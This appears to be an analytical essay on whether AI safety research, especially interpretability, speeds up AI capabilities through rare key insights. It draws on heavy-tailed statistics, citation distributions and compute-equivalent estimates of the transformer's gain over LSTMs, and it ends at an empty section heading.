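# Rare key insights and the estimated capability side effects of AI safety research

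## The argument from rare key insights

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, for example by training them to follow instructions faithfully or by finding out what happens inside them. Some of this work also makes the systems more capable, a side effect called a capability externality. A method that gets a language model to follow instructions more reliably makes it a better assistant for everybody, including the people using it to build the next model. People who fear that very powerful AI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it see this as a drawback, because it leaves less time to learn how.

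Safety researchers and their critics disagree about how much a safety paper is likely to advance AI capabilities. A researcher with a paper to publish will often say the effect is negligible, because thousands of AI papers come out every month and hardly any change how the leading companies train their models, so one more is unlikely to. A critic answers that a paper with an insight as important as the transformer would also look like just another paper when it came out.

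The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the neural network design behind today's large language models. Before that, the main kind of language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one step at a time. An LSTM keeps a fixed-length list of numbers as its memory and overwrites part of it at every word, so anything it needs from a word 500 places back has to survive 500 rounds of overwriting. The steps also have to run in order, which leaves much of the capacity of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once unused. A transformer instead uses an operation called attention. For each position in a text, it computes a score against the other positions it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those positions. It can therefore draw on a word 500 places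 back in one step. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so long texts take much more computation, but in training the transformer can process all positions in parallel. That made it practical to train much larger models on much more text.

The transformer is the standard example of a key insight, a single idea that improves capabilities far more than almost any other research result. The critic worries that safety research might produce another such insight.

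### How people estimate the effect of one paper

The claim that one more paper hardly matters is a marginal estimate, meaning an estimate of how much one additional paper or project changes the pace of AI progress. The quantity being estimated is counterfactual acceleration, or how much earlier a capability arrives because somebody published a given paper. For the worry about powerful AI, the relevant acceleration is at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, including unreleased ones. A paper that helps a university group rediscover something a leading lab did privately last year speeds up the university group but not the frontier.

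People usually start by counting how many papers in a safety field, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), have changed how a leading lab trains its best models. They tend to find very few, or none. Many papers report improvements on small models, but most of these improvements fade in larger ones. Labs also hear far more proposals than they can test, so they usually don't pursue an idea that lacks a convincing experiment.

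The other common step is to compare the size of the safety field with that of AI research as a whole. Suppose, in round numbers, that one AI researcher in ten works on safety, and that safety work done without regard for its side effects advances capabilities a tenth as much per person as work that aims to advance them. Safety research then supplies about 1 percent of the progress that comes from research. Progress also comes from more chips, more money and experience with products. If research accounts for 30 percent of the total, safety research accounts for 0.3 percent, and a whole year of it brings AI forward by about one day. If that year produces a thousand papers, each brings AI forward by about a minute and a half on average.

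A defender of publishing can be quite pessimistic about the effects of faster AI progress and still make the case. If a month of faster AI does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, then on these numbers the harm from the whole field is still only 3 percent of the benefit.

All the inputs are guesses, and people most dispute the figure of a tenth for how much safety work advances capabilities. Some think the figure is close to one, or well above one for the best safety work, which would make the result ten or more times larger. The estimate of a tenth mostly rests on somebody's impression of the papers they have read, almost all of which were ordinary.

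### The objection in five premises

The critic's argument has five premises:

1. A few ideas produce most AI progress.
2. Averages drawn from ordinary papers therefore mislead, because they leave out the rare results that supply most of the total.
3. Publication brings such an idea appreciably sooner.
4. Nobody can reliably pick the idea out beforehand.
5. Safety research can produce one.

Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, stated the main argument in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about a 2022 language-model design that drew on interpretability findings. Chan wrote that because "so few capability advances stick," each case gives very little signal, but "the impact of a single interp-inspired capability advance would be potentially very large." Chan did not think the 2022 design should change anyone's opinion much, and has elsewhere pressed critics for examples.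 The post's author expected the design and a successor to have little effect on when powerful AI arrives, but began to take the downsides of publishing more seriously.

Whether a few ideas produce most AI progress is a historical question. Someone in the same thread asked which additions to the structure of neural networks had lasted, apart from attention. The reply listed skip connections (which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged), better ways of encoding the position of words, and layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range. The shortness of the list fits the critic's view, but the reply was offhand and covered only network design. Better data and more efficient use of chips are also progress, and those gains may well come in many small steps.

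If progress is that concentrated, the step about averages is mostly arithmetic. In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare, very large values can pull the average far above the typical value. Suppose that one safety paper in 10,000 contains a key insight and brings AI forward by six months, and that the others don't bring it forward at all. The average paper then brings AI forward by 26 minutes, about seventeen times the earlier estimate. Someone who checked a thousand of these papers would probably find none that had brought AI forward.

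But the comparison of field sizes gives the defender a decent reply to those particular numbers. A thousand papers a year at 26 minutes each comes to 18 days, or 5 percent of a year's progress. Under the earlier assumptions, a tenth of all AI researchers working full time on capabilities would supply only 3 percent. On the critic's figures, then, safety researchers would advance AI more than the same number of people working full time on capabilities.

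An estimate that divides the overall pace of AI progress among researchers already counts rare successes like the transformer, because they are part of that pace. It can still get the division wrong. If safety researchers find key insights at a tenth of the usual rate, the earlier estimate holds however concentrated progress is, although more concentrated progress makes the harm less frequent and larger when it occurs. The expected harm is much higher only if safety research is better at producing rare insights than one would expect from its ordinary papers.

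Safety researchers often try to understand why a network behaves as it does, while much capability research consists of trying modifications and keeping whatever works. Understanding may be the better route to a new design. But clever ideas have never been scarce in AI, and many of the large gains went to labs that ignored most of them and spent their money on bigger versions of the systems they already had.

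If another group would have found the same idea three months later, publishing it speeds up the field by three months, however valuable the idea is. The speedup is smaller if a lab was already using the idea in private, or if nobody tests the idea until the second group comes along. The critic therefore can't attribute the transformer's whole contribution to AI to the 2017 paper. The paper's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if those researchers hadn't published it.

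The fullest statement of the worry that safety research could produce a key insight is *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of very powerful AI. Soares supported interpretability research and guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But Soares thought that a field that succeeded well enough to matter was "going to start stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us." If that is right, an absence of such improvements so far would be weak reassurance, since it may only mean that the field has not yet learned very much.

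One commenter on the post held that effective alignment research (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) is "very powerful capability research, almost by definition," because being able to steer a powerful system is itself a capability. Another had doubted that interpretability would contribute to capabilities, but relayed an argument that this could change because trial and error with model design gets more expensive as models grow, so researchers may look for ideas in places they used to ignore. A third questioned the picture of a single big insight, arguing that interpretability tools will improve as cars did, through "ten thousand slight changes" by people who use them. The same commenter accepted that such tools would probably speed up AI, perhaps by six months over five years, which would be a sizable capability externality without any key insight. The commenter thought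 the speedup worth accepting to let everyone look inside their models.

Some people think interpretability has already helped capabilities, and are pleased about it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which defends the field against the charge that it has achieved little, points to image classifiers and language-model designs that grew out of interpretability findings. It also argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. That broader claim is weaker evidence that safety research helps capabilities than it seems, because most researchers who analyze their networks are not doing safety research.

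### Which conclusions need which premises

The critic's most modest conclusion is that a long run of harmless papers does not show that the expected harm is small. It relies only on the claim that a few ideas produce most progress and on the point about averages. Someone who thinks safety research will never produce a key insight can accept this conclusion, but must defend that opinion on grounds other than the track record.

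It takes more to show that the expected harm is actually larger than the marginal estimate. Safety research must be able to produce a key insight, and publication must bring that insight forward by a good stretch of time. These two quantities multiply:

expected acceleration per paper ≈ (chance that the paper contains a key insight) × (how much sooner the insight arrives because of it)

A one-in-10,000 chance of speeding up progress by six months gave an expected speedup of 26 minutes. If a rival group was only two weeks behind, the same chance gives two minutes, about the same as the defender's original estimate. A critic can therefore be right that progress is concentrated in a few insights and that safety research can produce them, but still overestimate the speedup if others would soon have found the same insight.

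Neither conclusion depends on the premise that nobody can recognize a key insight beforehand, but deciding what to do does. If authors or reviewers could spot the dangerous paper, they could hold it back and publish the rest, and the average would matter little in practice. The argument applies to a researcher whose paper looks ordinary only if they can't spot it. The conclusion that this researcher should hesitate to publish therefore needs all five premises, along with a judgment about how much the delay would harm safety work.

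MIRI adopted a policy that suits someone who believes all five. In 2018, as *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* recounts, it made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default," so that results stayed inside the organization unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Five years later, Soares made a milder request, asking interpretability researchers to keep their work closed insofar as they gain understanding that "could significantly advance the capabilities frontier." This assumes that they will notice when they have such understanding. Soares also wanted a network across organizations whose members would share results freely among themselves and promise not to use them to push the frontier. Members would not have to know in advance which of their results was the important one.

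## What a heavy tail does to an average

When a safety researcher says that the average paper in the field barely speeds up AI, "average" can mean several things. It can mean the effect of a typical paper, usually the median, with half of all papers doing more and half doing less. It can mean the sample average, which is the total effect of the papers people have looked at divided by the number of those papers. Or it can mean the expected effect, which is the average over everything the field might produce, weighted by probability. For many everyday quantities, the choice hardly matters. In a random group of a hundred adults, the median and average height will usually both be within a few centimetres of the true average.

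A heavy tail can make the mean much larger than the median. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 papers each bring the frontier forward by one hour, and the last brings it forward by six months, or about 4,380 hours. The median is one hour. The total is 5,379 hours, so the mean is about 5.4 hours, and the one big paper supplies 81 percent of the total. Now suppose someone picks 100 of the papers at random to estimate how much the field speeds up AI. Nine times out of ten, the sample misses the big paper and its average is exactly one hour. Otherwise its average is about 45 hours, so no sample of 100 gives an estimate close to the true mean.

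Over many repetitions, the sample averages come out to 5.4 hours on average, but a reader of the literature has only one sample. Its average is probably too low, and the reader can't tell from the sample, because a hundred papers worth an hour each look the same whether or not a six-month paper exists outside the sample.

Reasoning with expected values is still valid when the tail is heavy. If all 1,000 authors publish, the frontier moves forward by 1,000 times the mean, and multiplying by the median instead would give an estimate five times too low. The expected effect is still the number to compare with the expected benefits of the research, which may be heavy-tailed too. The critic's argument also relies on expected values. But a heavy tail makes it unreliable to estimate the expected effect from a collection of ordinary papers.

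### The Pareto distribution

Real papers come in more than two sizes. The standard model of a quantity with many small values and a few enormous ones is the Pareto distribution, which has a minimum value and an exponent, α, that sets how quickly large values become rare:

share of papers with an effect larger than x = (minimum / x)^α

If α is 2, effects over 100 hours are a hundred times rarer than effects over 10 hours. If α is 1, they are only ten times rarer, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail. When α is greater than 1, the mean and median are:

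mean = minimum × α / (α − 1)

median = minimum × 2^(1/α)

With an exponent of 1.1, the mean is 11 times the minimum, the median is about 1.9 times the minimum, and about 93 percent of papers fall below the mean. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, by the physicist Newman, shows that the top fraction P of values holds P^((α − 1)/α) of the total, where α is the exponent. At 1.1, the top 1 percent of papers supply about 66 percent of the acceleration. Newman estimated roughly the same exponent for the fortunes of the richest Americans. (Newman reports it as 2.1 because the paper uses an exponent that is higher by one.) The rule that a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth corresponds to an exponent of about 1.16, according to a formula in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025).

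Sample averages are close to useless at such exponents. Under the 80/20 rule, it takes about 100 billion observations to estimate a mean as accurately as 30 observations would for a bell curve, according to Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). An earlier paper, *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018), put the requirement at more than a billion times as many observations as for a bell curve. No research literature is anywhere near that large. But the requirement drops very fast as the tail gets lighter, and for an exponent of 1.5 the book's figure is only 737. A survey of several hundred safety papers could therefore be nearly useless or fairly informative, depending on an exponent that nobody has measured for safety research.

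*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* recommends estimating the exponent first and calculating the mean from it. This works better because every paper above the minimum, including ordinary ones, provides some information about the exponent. By Newman's formula for the statistical error, 10,000 papers would give an exponent of 1.1 to within about 0.01, which puts the mean between 10 and 12 times the minimum. With 100 papers, the error is 0.11, and the mean could be anything from about 6 times the minimum to infinity. The method also assumes that key insights lie on the same curve as ordinary papers, which is hard to check without some key insights to look at.

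The mean is infinite when the exponent is 1 or less because the sum that defines it never stops growing. Suppose the minimum effect is one hour. At an exponent of exactly 1, papers with ten times the effect are ten times rarer, so papers worth 10 to 100 hours add as much to the mean as papers worth 1 to 10 hours. Papers worth 100 to 1,000 hours add the same amount, as does every tenfold range after that. Below 1, each range adds more than the one before it. At 1.1, each range adds only about 79 percent as much as the one before, and the mean is 11 hours.

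Any actual sample has a finite average. Newman explains that when the distribution's mean is infinite, this average varies enormously between samples, so the average of one sample does not predict the average of another.

The mean effect of an AI research paper can't actually be infinite, because a paper can't bring an idea forward by more time than the field would have needed to find it otherwise. If that time is never more than ten years, no paper accelerates AI by more than ten years, and the mean is finite whatever the exponent. But the mean then depends on the cap, almost entirely so when the tail is very heavy. The table gives the mean effect in hours when the minimum effect is one hour and any effect above the cap counts as equal to the cap.

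| Exponent | Cap of one year | Cap of ten years | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 11 |
| 1.0 | 10.1 | 12.4 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 186 | 591 | infinite |

People who study pandemics and wars have argued about the same problem. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, proposed a way to calculate the mean of a quantity that looks unbounded in the data but has a very high ceiling. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applied it to pandemic deaths, which look as if they had an infinite mean although no pandemic can kill more people than are alive. Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, objected that there are infinitely many ways to build in the ceiling, and that each gives a different mean. The means in the table also depend on how the ceiling is built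 in. With an exponent of 0.5 and a one-year cap, the mean is 186 hours if larger effects count as one year, but 94 hours if effects above one year never occur and the rest of the curve keeps its shape. Someone who believes in a tail that heavy should give a wide range for the expected harm and explain where the ceiling comes from.

### How much a clean record rules out

A defender of publishing can use the track record without assuming a particular distribution, just by counting breakthroughs. Suppose someone has checked 500 safety papers and found none that noticeably sped up progress at the frontier. How common could such papers still be?

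Medical researchers use the "rule of three" to estimate how common a side effect could still be when nobody in a trial suffered it. After n cases without an event, the data are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any rate up to about 3/n. The same rule applies to research papers. If each paper independently has a chance p of being a breakthrough, the chance of seeing none in n papers is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30, and warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment doesn't cause the side effect.

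For 500 papers the upper limit is 0.6 percent. If each breakthrough brings AI forward by a year, that allows up to 2.2 days of acceleration per paper. The defender's estimate from the comparison of field sizes was a minute and a half, about 2,000 times less. Finding no breakthrough in 500 papers is compatible with both figures. To lower the upper limit to a minute and a half, somebody would have to check about a million papers and find no breakthrough in any of them.

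Critics can misuse this result too, because the upper limit is the highest rate that the count alone doesn't exclude, and it can be far above any sensible best guess. A field with a thousand papers a year and a breakthrough rate of 0.6 percent would bring AI forward by six years every year, which nobody believes. Drug regulators have a similar problem when they use the rule of three to assign frequencies to some side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make these side effects look more common than they are. A defender can fairly say that the expected harm is much lower than 2.2 days per paper, but has to argue this from the comparison of field sizes.

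The rule also assumes that the people checking would have noticed a breakthrough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects, and for how long. Checks on AI papers are often not very thorough or long, and they can miss a breakthrough if a lab adopts the idea years after publication or does so without telling anyone.

It also matters whether new papers resemble old ones. *Missing data as data* reasonably argues that zero reports from nearly a whole population are much stronger evidence than zero reports from a small part of it. If 99 percent of a city's residents report no burglary, burglary there is rare. Likewise, someone who had checked every safety paper ever written would know a lot about what those papers did. But an author deciding whether to publish wants to know about the next paper, which is riskier than the old ones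 if Soares is right that interpretability will become more useful for capabilities as it succeeds.

One extreme event can show that a distribution has a heavy tail, but no number of ordinary events can rule one out. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* gives the example of Argentina's stock market, where a single day's crash in August 2019 showed that the tail was heavier than the earlier data suggested. Similarly, one clear case of a safety paper producing a key insight would change the estimate far more than another 500 harmless papers would.

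### Where heavy tails come from

The simplest reason to expect heavy tails in research is that the factors behind a paper's success multiply. A new way of training models has a large effect only if it works, keeps working in bigger models, runs well on existing chips and appeals to other groups enough for them to adopt it. If these factors multiply, a paper that is twice as good as usual on all four has 16 times the usual effect, while a paper that scores close to zero on any of them has almost no effect, however good it is otherwise. If the factors added up instead, the first paper would have only twice the usual effect, and the second would still have a respectable one.

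The physicist William Shockley sought to explain why some scientists in a laboratory published up to a hundred times as much as others. As *The fair reward problem* (2019) recounts, he treated a finished paper as the result of several abilities multiplied together, and found that the logarithm of the publication rate followed a bell curve. Statisticians call such a quantity lognormal. The bell curve appears because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and sums of many independent random numbers tend towards a bell curve. According to *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026), a lognormal also fits recent data on researchers' output much better than a power law, the family of curves that includes the Pareto distribution. The Q-model, which *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) tested on creative careers, applies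 similar reasoning to success, combining a personal factor with luck.

Heavy tails can also come from preferential attachment, in which whatever already has a lot tends to get more. A paper with many citations turns up in more literature searches and reference lists, so more people cite it. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) reports that studies of how misprints spread between reference lists suggest scientists copy about 80 percent of their citations from other papers' lists. Newman shows that if each paper gains citations at a rate proportional to the number it already has, plus a small constant so that uncited papers can gain some too, the citation counts of the most cited papers follow a power law.

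AI designs probably benefit from something similar. Once most labs use transformers, chip makers and programmers focus on making transformers run faster, which gives the next lab another reason to use them. Part of a key insight's contribution may therefore come from its early lead, and a slightly different idea with the same lead might have done nearly as well.

Knowing the causes doesn't settle which curve to use. Okamura (2025) explains in *Hidden memory and stochastic fluctuations in science* that steady proportional growth produces a power law, while adding random fluctuations to the growth rate can produce a lognormal. Multiplying factors together normally gives a lognormal, but Newman points out that it gives a true power law if the product can't fall below some floor.

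### The shape of citation counts

Nobody has a list of how far each AI paper moved the frontier. Citations are the closest measure with good data, and they are very unequal. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) examined ten computer science conferences from 2017. Although most of them rejected at least three quarters of submissions, citations of the accepted papers had long tails at all ten conferences four years later. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found the same general pattern in 106,622 papers from AI conferences, where a small number receive thousands of citations and most receive few.

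Researchers have disputed the exact shape of the citation distribution since the 1960s, when the historian of science Derek de Solla Price described it as a power law. Later work mostly favors a lighter tail. Brzezinski (2014), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, tested 2.2 million articles in 27 fields and rejected the power law in 13 of them, including computer science. In the other 14, the power law usually covered less than 1 percent of the papers, with exponents of about 2.2 to 3.7 on the scale where the 80/20 rule is 1.16. These exponents are well above the level needed for a finite mean. Thelwall (2016), in *Citation count distributions for large monodisciplinary journals*, found that a lognormal usually fit better than a modified power law in 50 journals, and *Scientometric engineering* (2021) found that the lognormal fit better for papers on the preprint server arXiv, except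 for roughly the top one in 100,000.

That exception is awkward because the critic expects to find the key insights at the extreme top, where the data are also thinnest. *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018) shows how easily a lognormal curve can be mistaken for a power law. Among the 1,500 most cited papers in a lognormal set, a fitted power law stayed close to the data for a long stretch and clearly failed only for the last 20. The paper also argues that because ordinary and highly cited papers lie on one lognormal curve, one can use the whole curve to calculate how often a country or institution will produce a breakthrough. If that held for capability gains, the defender's ordinary papers would be better evidence than the critic allows.

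How reliable a sample average is under a lognormal distribution depends on the distribution's spread, measured by σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. The mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median. For citations, Okamura gives a usual σ of 1 to 1.4, which makes the mean only 1.6 to 2.7 times the median and puts between 9 and 18 percent of all citations in the top 1 percent of papers. If safety papers' effects on capabilities were spread out like that, a random sample of 500 would usually get the average right to within about a fifth, and the critic's point about averages would have little force. But a lognormal distribution can still have a harmful tail if σ is large enough. With a σ of 3, the mean is 90 times the median and the top 1 percent hold 75 percent of the total, more than under the Pareto distribution with exponent 1.1.

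There is little reason to think that capability gains have the same spread as citations. Citations measure attention, and Okamura lists the author's reputation, the prominence of the venue and chance among the things that attract it. In Li and colleagues' data, the most cited machine-learning papers include the transformer paper, with 21,210 citations, and the paper describing PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, with 7,370. PyTorch saved many people a lot of time, but it isn't an insight about how to make models more capable, and the citation counts don't show that the transformer contributed about three times as much to AI. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citations as only one of seven measures of a paper's value.

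Citation counts can also miss large effects, because a company may put an idea into its next model without publishing anything. They also do not show how soon somebody else would have had the idea. Estimates of how much computing power particular AI innovations save do not show this either, but unlike citation counts, they do measure capability.

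## How much AI progress came from a few large innovations

Researchers can measure an AI innovation by how much training compute it saves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a new method matches an old one's performance with a tenth of the compute, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, usually written 10×. This measure allows comparisons between different kinds of innovation, such as a new network design and a better way of choosing training text.

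### Why the gain can depend on compute

One number is enough only if the gain is the same for small and large models. To check this, researchers train models of several sizes with each method and record the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Part of the loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest usually falls as a power of the training compute C:

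old method: reducible loss = a · C^(−α)

new method: reducible loss = b · C^(−β)

The constants a and b set the heights of the two curves, and the exponents set how fast they fall. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C). A model trained with the old method on compute C performs as well as a model trained with the new method on compute C/f(C). Setting the two losses equal gives:

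a · C^(−α) = b · (C / f(C))^(−β)

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the new method's loss falls faster, the power of C is positive, and the gain grows with compute. If β is smaller than α, the gain shrinks with compute. An innovation whose gain changes with compute is scale-dependent. If the old method stops improving at some point, no amount of compute lets it catch up, so the gain is undefined.

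Small differences in the exponents matter a lot. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 for an LSTM and 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer. That makes 1 − α/β about 0.25, so the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows about 1.8-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

The formula is based on the least compute a transformer needs to match an LSTM that uses compute C. We can also start with a transformer that uses C and calculate how much compute an LSTM needs to match it, which gives (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1). The second result is larger because the LSTM then uses more than C, and LSTMs fall further behind as compute increases. The table shows both results, using the fitted constants of 39.7 for the LSTM and 74.9 for the transformer.

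| Training compute (operations) | Gain if the LSTM uses this much | Gain if the transformer uses this much |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7× | 14× |
| 10^18 | 22× | 62× |
| 10^20 | 70× | 280× |
| 10^22 | 220× | 1,300× |

Anyone comparing published figures has to know which question they answer. Gundlach and colleagues' main estimates start from the transformer's compute.

### Two changes account for most of the measured gain

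Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an estimate from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a gain of about 22,000×. But Ho and colleagues' method could not show which innovations were responsible.

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model with an older version to see how much worse the model gets. They used a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The results were modest:

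- A newer activation function, the simple operation applied to each number inside the network, gave 1.17×.
- A newer way of encoding the position of words gave 1.44× over the original one.
- Applying normalization before each block of the network instead of after it gave 1.87×, and a simpler kind of normalization gave 1.09×.
- AdamW, now a standard training procedure, gave 1.67× over a carefully tuned version of an older one.
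- Different schedules for adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, changed the result by less than 5 percent.

Even these figures overstate what the components contributed together. When the researchers reverted four components at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate effects predicts 3.55 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably work worse than in a Model T. The parts of a design fit each other, so replacing just one makes its contribution look larger than it is.

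They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same text. The exponent for how fast the loss fell with scale was 0.089 for the old transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, so years of refinements had barely changed it. The LSTM's exponent was much lower, at 0.067. At the smallest scales, going from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave only a 7.9× gain. Adding other papers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each piece of text) raised this to about 76×, still far below 22,000×.

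The other scale-dependent change Gundlach and colleagues identified was a correction to how labs divided compute between larger models and more training text. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase in compute on larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at roughly the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the 2020 recommendation would waste if the 2022 formula for the loss is correct, but did not measure the gain in their own training runs. The estimated gain depends on scale because the two recommendations differ more as compute grows.

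The current version of the paper extrapolates all this to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which it takes as the compute frontier in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 division of compute | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Innovations with the same gain at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

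The shares are measured on a log scale because the gains multiply. Two innovations worth 10× each make 100× together, so it is natural to credit each with half. By this measure, two changes account for 88 percent of the gains from 2012 to 2023. The first version of the paper put the total gain at 6,930×, and Gundlach and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract still gives that number.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

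The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, discussed the first version of the paper in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Ho found the case for scale dependence fairly persuasive but objected to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" from the experiments. Nobody has tested whether the two curves keep their slopes over that range.

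The total is also very sensitive to those slopes. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25 percent in either direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they kept the fitted constant unchanged instead, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The second test is less reasonable because it also changes the predicted losses in the range they had measured.

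The share of progress that came from the two large changes varies much less than the estimated total. If the gain from everything else stays at 2.6×, the two changes account for about 85 percent of the log gains when the total is 485×, about 91 percent when it is 35,860×, and about two thirds even when it is only 17×. The paper is therefore better evidence that a few innovations dominated than for any particular size of the transformer's gain.

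That conclusion would be weaker if better tuning made LSTMs scale better. The field took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and even leading labs got an important part wrong before the Chinchilla correction. Hardly anyone has put similar effort into scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned learning rates separately for each design and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version, but they accept that a much larger search might find a recipe that scales better.

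However, counting operations leaves out the transformer's advantage of parallel training. Even if an LSTM needed no more operations than a transformer, training it on a vast amount of text would take far longer.

The "2023 frontier" is also rather low, because it comes from a trend line through many notable models. Ho and colleagues put the most compute-intensive models of that period at about 10^25 operations, nearly a thousand times more. At that scale, the fitted curves would put the transformer's advantage over an LSTM above 10,000×. That extrapolation is even harder to trust, but if it held, progress would be more concentrated in a few innovations.

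Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts designs as a 2× gain at every scale, but the gain could be larger. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research organization Forethought, cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating about 7× at 10^22 operations and the other 20× at 10^20. Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the total to nearly 12,000× and reduce the transformer's share from 72 to about 63 percent. Progress would still come mostly from a few innovations, with mixture-of-experts as the third.

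Even a perfect measurement of how much progress came from large innovations would depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, all trained by the same method. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. Measuring from 2012 therefore includes the transformer as one enormous innovation, while measuring from 2018 includes only what came after it.

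### Why an earlier estimate was so much lower

Ho and colleagues first estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2×, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. They raised the estimate to 9.6× in the published conference version, with a 90 percent interval from 4.3× to 34.5×. In both versions, they equate the gain with nearly two years of progress, or a fifth to a quarter of the gains from better methods over nine years.

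They reached these figures by fitting a statistical formula to published results and some evaluations of their own for about 230 language models, without training the competing designs themselves. The formula predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and its year of publication. A further term lowers the reducible loss of every transformer by the same percentage, and the best fit for that percentage in the first version was 4.6 percent. Loss falls so slowly with compute that an older design would have needed about seven times as much compute to make up this small difference.

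This method can underestimate a scale-dependent innovation, because it barely allows the transformer's gain to grow with compute. In the first version the gain is 6.6× at 10^22 operations and 7.2× at 10^25. If the true gain grew much faster, the formula would tend to attribute the rest to the year of publication, since later models also used more compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) imagines that everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and then only makes them bigger. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, Byrnes argues, Ho's method would show a tenfold improvement in methods after 2018, although nobody had invented anything after the switch. A commenter replied that comparing models of equal compute from different years should in principle prevent this, but agreed that compute and year are so strongly correlated in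 the data that the results are very noisy.

The same problem weakens one of Ho and colleagues' arguments against treating the transformer as a pivotal innovation. They reasoned that if it had been pivotal, progress should have slowed after its release, and they found no sign of a slowdown. But if the transformer's gain grows with compute, progress can look steady for years while labs build larger versions of the same design.

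Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure of 60× for the transformer from Ho and colleagues. It is probably the 61× that Ho and colleagues quote from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 translation system to translate English into French equally well. The 61× therefore covers three years of progress on one task, including improvements other than attention. The 7.2× is instead an average difference between transformers and a mixture of other designs, some of them newer than the transformer, after the formula has removed the general trend over time.

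The critic's argument is about time, and the amount of time a compute-equivalent gain represents is proportional to the gain's logarithm. If efficiency doubles every eight months, the activation function's 1.17× equals about two months of progress, 7.2× equals about two years, and the transformer's 352× equals more than five and a half years. The transformer's gain is therefore about 37 times the activation function's when measured in months, compared with about 300 times when the multipliers are compared directly. These figures measure the size of each improvement, not how much sooner it arrived because of any one paper.

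The gap between a typical paper and the transformer is much larger than that comparison suggests, because the ablations tested only innovations that the field had kept. The citation data from AI conferences covered more than 100,000 papers. If three papers in a collection that size contain key insights, the rate is about one in 35,000, less than a third of the one in 10,000 in the critic's example. The critic can still argue that safety research produces key insights at a higher rate, but the history of language models does not support that claim.

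### Progress since the transformer

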